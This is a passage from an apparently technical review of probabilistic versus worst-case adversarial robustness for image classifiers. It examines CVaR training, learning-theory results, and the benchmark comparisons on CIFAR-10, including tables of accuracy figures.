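*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it uses a network of DALE's size. In it, a ResNet-18 trained with a low-compute method reached 50.45% accuracy under full AutoAttack, while DALE's 51.7% was measured under PGD alone.

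Scale accounts for much of the progress, but it may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack by training on 300 million synthetic images. From the trend across many networks, they predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take far more computing than is practical. People in a small study also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. To withstand every perturbation in the box, a network would have to give those images labels that people reject.

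## Robustness to most perturbations instead of all

DALE limits the side effects of worst-case training, but it still trains against the most harmful perturbations it can find. In 2022, Pappas and his coauthors removed the worst case from the objective. Under their definition, a classifier is probabilistically robust at an image if it gives the right answer for at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, it may fail on up to 1% of them. Measuring this fraction requires a probability distribution over Δ, and the experiments draw perturbations uniformly from the box.

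### From the maximum to a quantile

Adversarial training scores each image by its highest loss. Robey and colleagues replace this maximum with the (1 − ρ)-quantile, the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of Q₁₋ρ[ ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here Q is the quantile of the loss over random draws of δ for one image. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the quantile is 1 when more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause errors, and 0 otherwise. The objective is then the share of images on which the classifier is not probabilistically robust.

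The authors argue for the change on the grounds that a few rare perturbations cause most of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training and most of the increase in the number of examples a learner needs. They cite evidence that adversarial examples lie in regions of very small volume. Control engineers have long reasoned similarly, designing systems to stay within their limits with high probability instead of under every disturbance. The argument suits sensor noise better than an attacker, who searches for those rare perturbations.

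Two earlier methods also fall between the average and the worst case. One averages a high power of the loss, and the other averages its exponential. Robey and colleagues object that these methods' settings have no clear relation to robustness, whereas ρ is a failure rate that an engineer can specify.

### Why the algorithm minimises CVaR

Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations. The loss is 0.1 for 95 of them, 1 for four and 8 for the last one. With ρ = 0.05, the possible scores for this image are:

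| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.215 |
| Quantile | 0.1 |
| CVaR (mean of the worst 5%) | 2.4 |
| Maximum | 8 |

The quantile is 0.1 because only five perturbations have a higher loss, which is exactly the permitted share. It would still be 0.1 if the largest loss were 80. Slightly reducing the five high losses doesn't change the quantile, so its gradient can't guide training to reduce them. CVaR is the average of those five losses, so it changes when any one of them does. It is never below the quantile, so a low CVaR guarantees a low quantile, and no other convex upper bound on the quantile is tighter.

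The substitution has a drawback, because CVaR depends only on the worst 5% of losses, whose size the quantile ignores. In the example, training on CVaR works to reduce the loss of 8, although the definition of probabilistic robustness allows the network to fail there. CVaR equals the mean at ρ = 1 and approaches the maximum as ρ approaches zero, so one algorithm can cover the range from average to worst case.

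CVaR is also convenient to compute, because it is the solution of a simple minimisation:

CVaR = min over α of { α + (1/ρ) · average over δ of [ℓ(δ) − α]₊ }

In the example, α = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 20 × 0.115 = 2.4. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. **Inner step.** For each image, draw 20 random perturbations and find the share whose loss is at least α. Raise α if that share is greater than ρ, and lower it if the share is smaller. Repeat with new draws.
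2. **Outer step.** Adjust the weights to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed α. Perturbations with losses below α contribute nothing.

The inner problem is convex in α for any network, so it avoids the local maxima that can trap PGD. But 20 draws are few when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.01 and the paper's step size of 1, an update raises α by 4 if one of the 20 losses exceeds it and lowers α by 1 if none does. These jumps are large compared with typical cross-entropy losses, which probably helps explain the unstable training that the authors suspected at small ρ.

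### A calculation with two Gaussian classes

The paper's main theorem concerns two Gaussian classes and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball. For any fixed ρ above zero and up to 1/2, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best clean error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. At ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink. Robey and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy vanishes in high dimensions.

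The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this happens. Two equally likely classes have centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2 from it, and unit variance in every direction. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Perturbations have a maximum length of 1.

| Requirement | Error in 100 dimensions (%) | Error in 3,072 dimensions (%) |
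|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean point | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct on 99% of perturbations | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Correct on every perturbation | 15.9 | 15.9 |

An attacker moves a point the full distance of 1 straight towards the boundary. A random perturbation is usually almost as long, but its length is spread over all the dimensions, so it moves the point very little towards the boundary. In 100 dimensions, 99% of random perturbations move the point less than 0.23 in that direction. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 99% move it less than 0.042.

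The same classifier is optimal for all three requirements, so this case has no trade-off to remove. The gap closes because the requirement becomes weaker as the dimension grows, and an attacker can still cause an error rate of 15.9%. When one class is more common, the best boundary depends on ρ, but in high dimensions it approaches the best boundary for clean points.

The box used in the experiments has a similar geometry. Its half-width is 8/255, so a uniform random perturbation typically shifts a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.018 along any given direction, while the worst perturbation can shift it by up to 1.74. In the experiments, ordinary training did not make image networks almost as accurate under most noise as on clean images. It would have done so if the networks behaved like the theorem's classifiers.

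### How many examples a learner needs

Robey and colleagues also prove that, for some families of classifiers, probabilistically robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning, while worst-case learning needs more. For tolerances of 1% and above, their proof uses eight inputs and 256 classifiers, one for each subset of the inputs. Each classifier makes errors near the inputs in its subset, but only in regions whose total probability around any point is at most 1%.

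Under the worst-case rule these errors count, so the learner has to distinguish many patterns of failure. With a tolerance of 1%, none of them count, so every classifier in the family has the same loss and the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. As with the earlier proofs about worst-case learning, image networks may not belong to such a family.

In *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (2022), Raman, Subedi and Tewari showed that the advantage is not general. They considered learners that must choose a classifier from a given family, as happens when training a network of fixed design. For every ρ below 1, they constructed a family that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but that no such learner can learn with probabilistic robustness. Every classifier in the family errs on exactly a share ρ of the perturbations around certain inputs, so any further error, however rare, exceeds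 the tolerance, making the problem as hard as in the worst case. For any number of examples, there is a population on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of failing on more than an eighth of inputs, even though the family contains a perfect classifier.

Raman and colleagues also found a way to avoid this. Learning succeeds for every family that is learnable in the ordinary sense if the learner has to meet a tolerance ρ but is compared with the best classifier at a stricter tolerance ρ*. The bound on the number of examples grows roughly as 1/(ρ − ρ*)², so halving the difference between the tolerances about quadruples it. The learner minimises a loss that rises gradually from 0 to 1 between the two tolerances, so one more rare error no longer changes it abruptly.

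If some classifier in the family withstands every perturbation, then adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss, also gives probabilistic robustness when it has enough examples, whatever the distribution of perturbations. No known CIFAR-10 network meets that condition, but the result is a reason to expect adversarial training to help against random noise too.

### The 2022 experiments

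Robey and colleagues tested their algorithm, here called CVaR training, on ResNet-18 networks with the usual box of perturbations for CIFAR-10. They drew 100 random perturbations for each test image and counted the image as robust at ρ = 0.01 if the network classified it correctly under at least 99 of them.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Images robust at ρ = 0.01 (%) |
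|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Ordinary training with random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| PGD training | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| CVaR training | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

On CIFAR-10, CVaR training kept nearly all the clean accuracy of ordinary training and had the largest share of robust images, 5.65 points more than DALE, the best baseline. The paper claims a lead of more than six points over all baselines, which is true of PGD training but not of DALE. The lead over the best baseline was smaller on SVHN, at 1.8 points, and on MNIST, at 0.2. CVaR training gave no protection against an attacker on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy under PGD was even lower than that of ordinary training.

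Much of the lead comes from clean accuracy. An image that the network misclassifies will rarely pass the noise test, so clean accuracy effectively limits the robust share. Dividing the last column by clean accuracy gives about 94% for CVaR training and 98% for both PGD training and DALE. Adversarial training got fewer images right, but its correct answers were more stable under noise.

The test is imprecise at this tolerance. With 100 draws, a network that fails on 2% of the perturbations around an image, twice the permitted share, still has about a 40% chance of passing.

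In a separate sweep, Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ raised accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy, as the theory predicts. For the main table, they chose ρ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to give more probabilistic robustness. A ρ above 1 cannot be a share of perturbations. It makes the inner step lower α every time, and once α is below every loss, the outer step averages over all the draws. Training with such values is therefore ordinary training on random noise, with a different step size. This weakens the claim that ρ is easy to interpret, and it means the gains may have come more from averaging over noise than from the worst few perturbations.

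The noise baseline in the table seems to contradict that explanation, since it scored almost exactly the same as ordinary training. Later results suggest this baseline was unusually weak.

### A larger comparison

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. The latter were more accurate on clean images and had a smaller gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the gap in the average probability of withstanding noise was 3.9 points with CVaR training and 11.4 with PGD training.

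The benchmark measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last column below shows that score multiplied by clean accuracy, for comparison with the 2022 measure. The other figures are the benchmark's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Under 10-step PGD (%) | Robust at ρ = 0.01, share of correct images (%) | Robust at ρ = 0.01, share of all images (%) |
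|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.85 | 0.01 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17 | 0.28 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR training | 89.91 | 41.79 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| PGD training | 83.83 | 50.86 | 98.01 | 82.2 |

The ranking reverses depending on which images are counted, with PGD training best among correctly classified images and worst among all images. Zhang and colleagues consider it inconsistent that the 2022 evaluation code includes misclassified images, because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not usefully robust. But the 2022 definition requires the true label, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure, and including these images lowers a network's score. The score over all images is more useful for judging whether a network gives the right answer under noise, while the score over correctly classified images shows how far noise disturbs correct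 answers.

Training on one random perturbation per image beat CVaR training on both measures, and each pass through the data took 3 seconds instead of 61. PGD training took 30 seconds per pass, so the benchmark also contradicts the 2022 claim that CVaR training needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

The CVaR networks in the two papers behaved very differently, perhaps because ρ differed. Those in the benchmark had lower clean accuracy but reached 41.79% under PGD, compared with 0.71% in the 2022 paper. They were still not robust, since their accuracy fell to zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which, like BETA, targets the margin between classes. The errors were evidently still there but harder for PGD to find.

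PGD training had a clearer advantage under stronger noise. When perturbations came from a box almost four times as wide as the one used in training, correctly classified images kept their label under 94.9% of perturbations after PGD training, but only 68.3% after CVaR training and 70.5% after noise training. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods for probabilistic robustness. Noise training's results are a reason for caution, since its clean accuracy was about 10 points higher than PGD training's and it did best of the four methods on the 2022 measure.

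A variant of adversarial training in the benchmark came closer to combining the advantages. It uses the KL divergence to find perturbations, as TRADES does, but trains on them with cross-entropy. Its clean accuracy was 87.55%, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.77%, and 98.14% of its correctly classified images were robust at ρ = 0.01.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) also starts from adversarial training, and proposes giving less weight to the adversarial examples with the highest losses. Compared with PGD training, this raised a ResNet-18's probability of withstanding noise at the largest scale tested on CIFAR-10 from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy under PGD attack from 45.8% to 32.5%.

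### Who chooses the distribution

Saying that a network withstands 99% of perturbations is meaningful only if their distribution is specified. Uniform noise is convenient, but real disturbances such as motion blur or a faulty sensor have their own patterns, which the designer may not know in advance. Adversarial training may have an advantage here because it needs only the set Δ, not a distribution over it. In the benchmark, PGD-trained networks withstood uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise better than networks trained on the same kind of noise they were tested on.

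Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, offer a way to evaluate a network when the distribution is unknown. They specify a set of allowed distributions and look for the one under which the network is least likely to be right. To search that set, they train a small model that generates perturbations from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which may depend on the image, its label or both. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a box of half-width 8/255, the average probability of a correct answer on images it normally gets right was:

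| Perturbations | Probability of a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.30 |
| Learned distribution, same for every image | 91.10 |
| Learned distribution, dependent on the label | 86.51 |
| Learned distribution, dependent on the image | 95.01 |
| Ten-step PGD attack | 6.33 |

A network that looks almost perfectly robust under uniform noise can fail on more than an eighth of perturbations from another distribution in the same box. The designer still has to choose which distributions to allow. Wang and colleagues prove that if every distribution is allowed, including those that always produce the same perturbation, the measure reduces to worst-case robustness.

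They describe their estimates as conservative, but the search does not always find the least favourable distribution. A distribution chosen separately for each image should do at least as much harm as one shared by all images, yet in the table it did less. These figures are therefore upper estimates, like accuracy under PGD.
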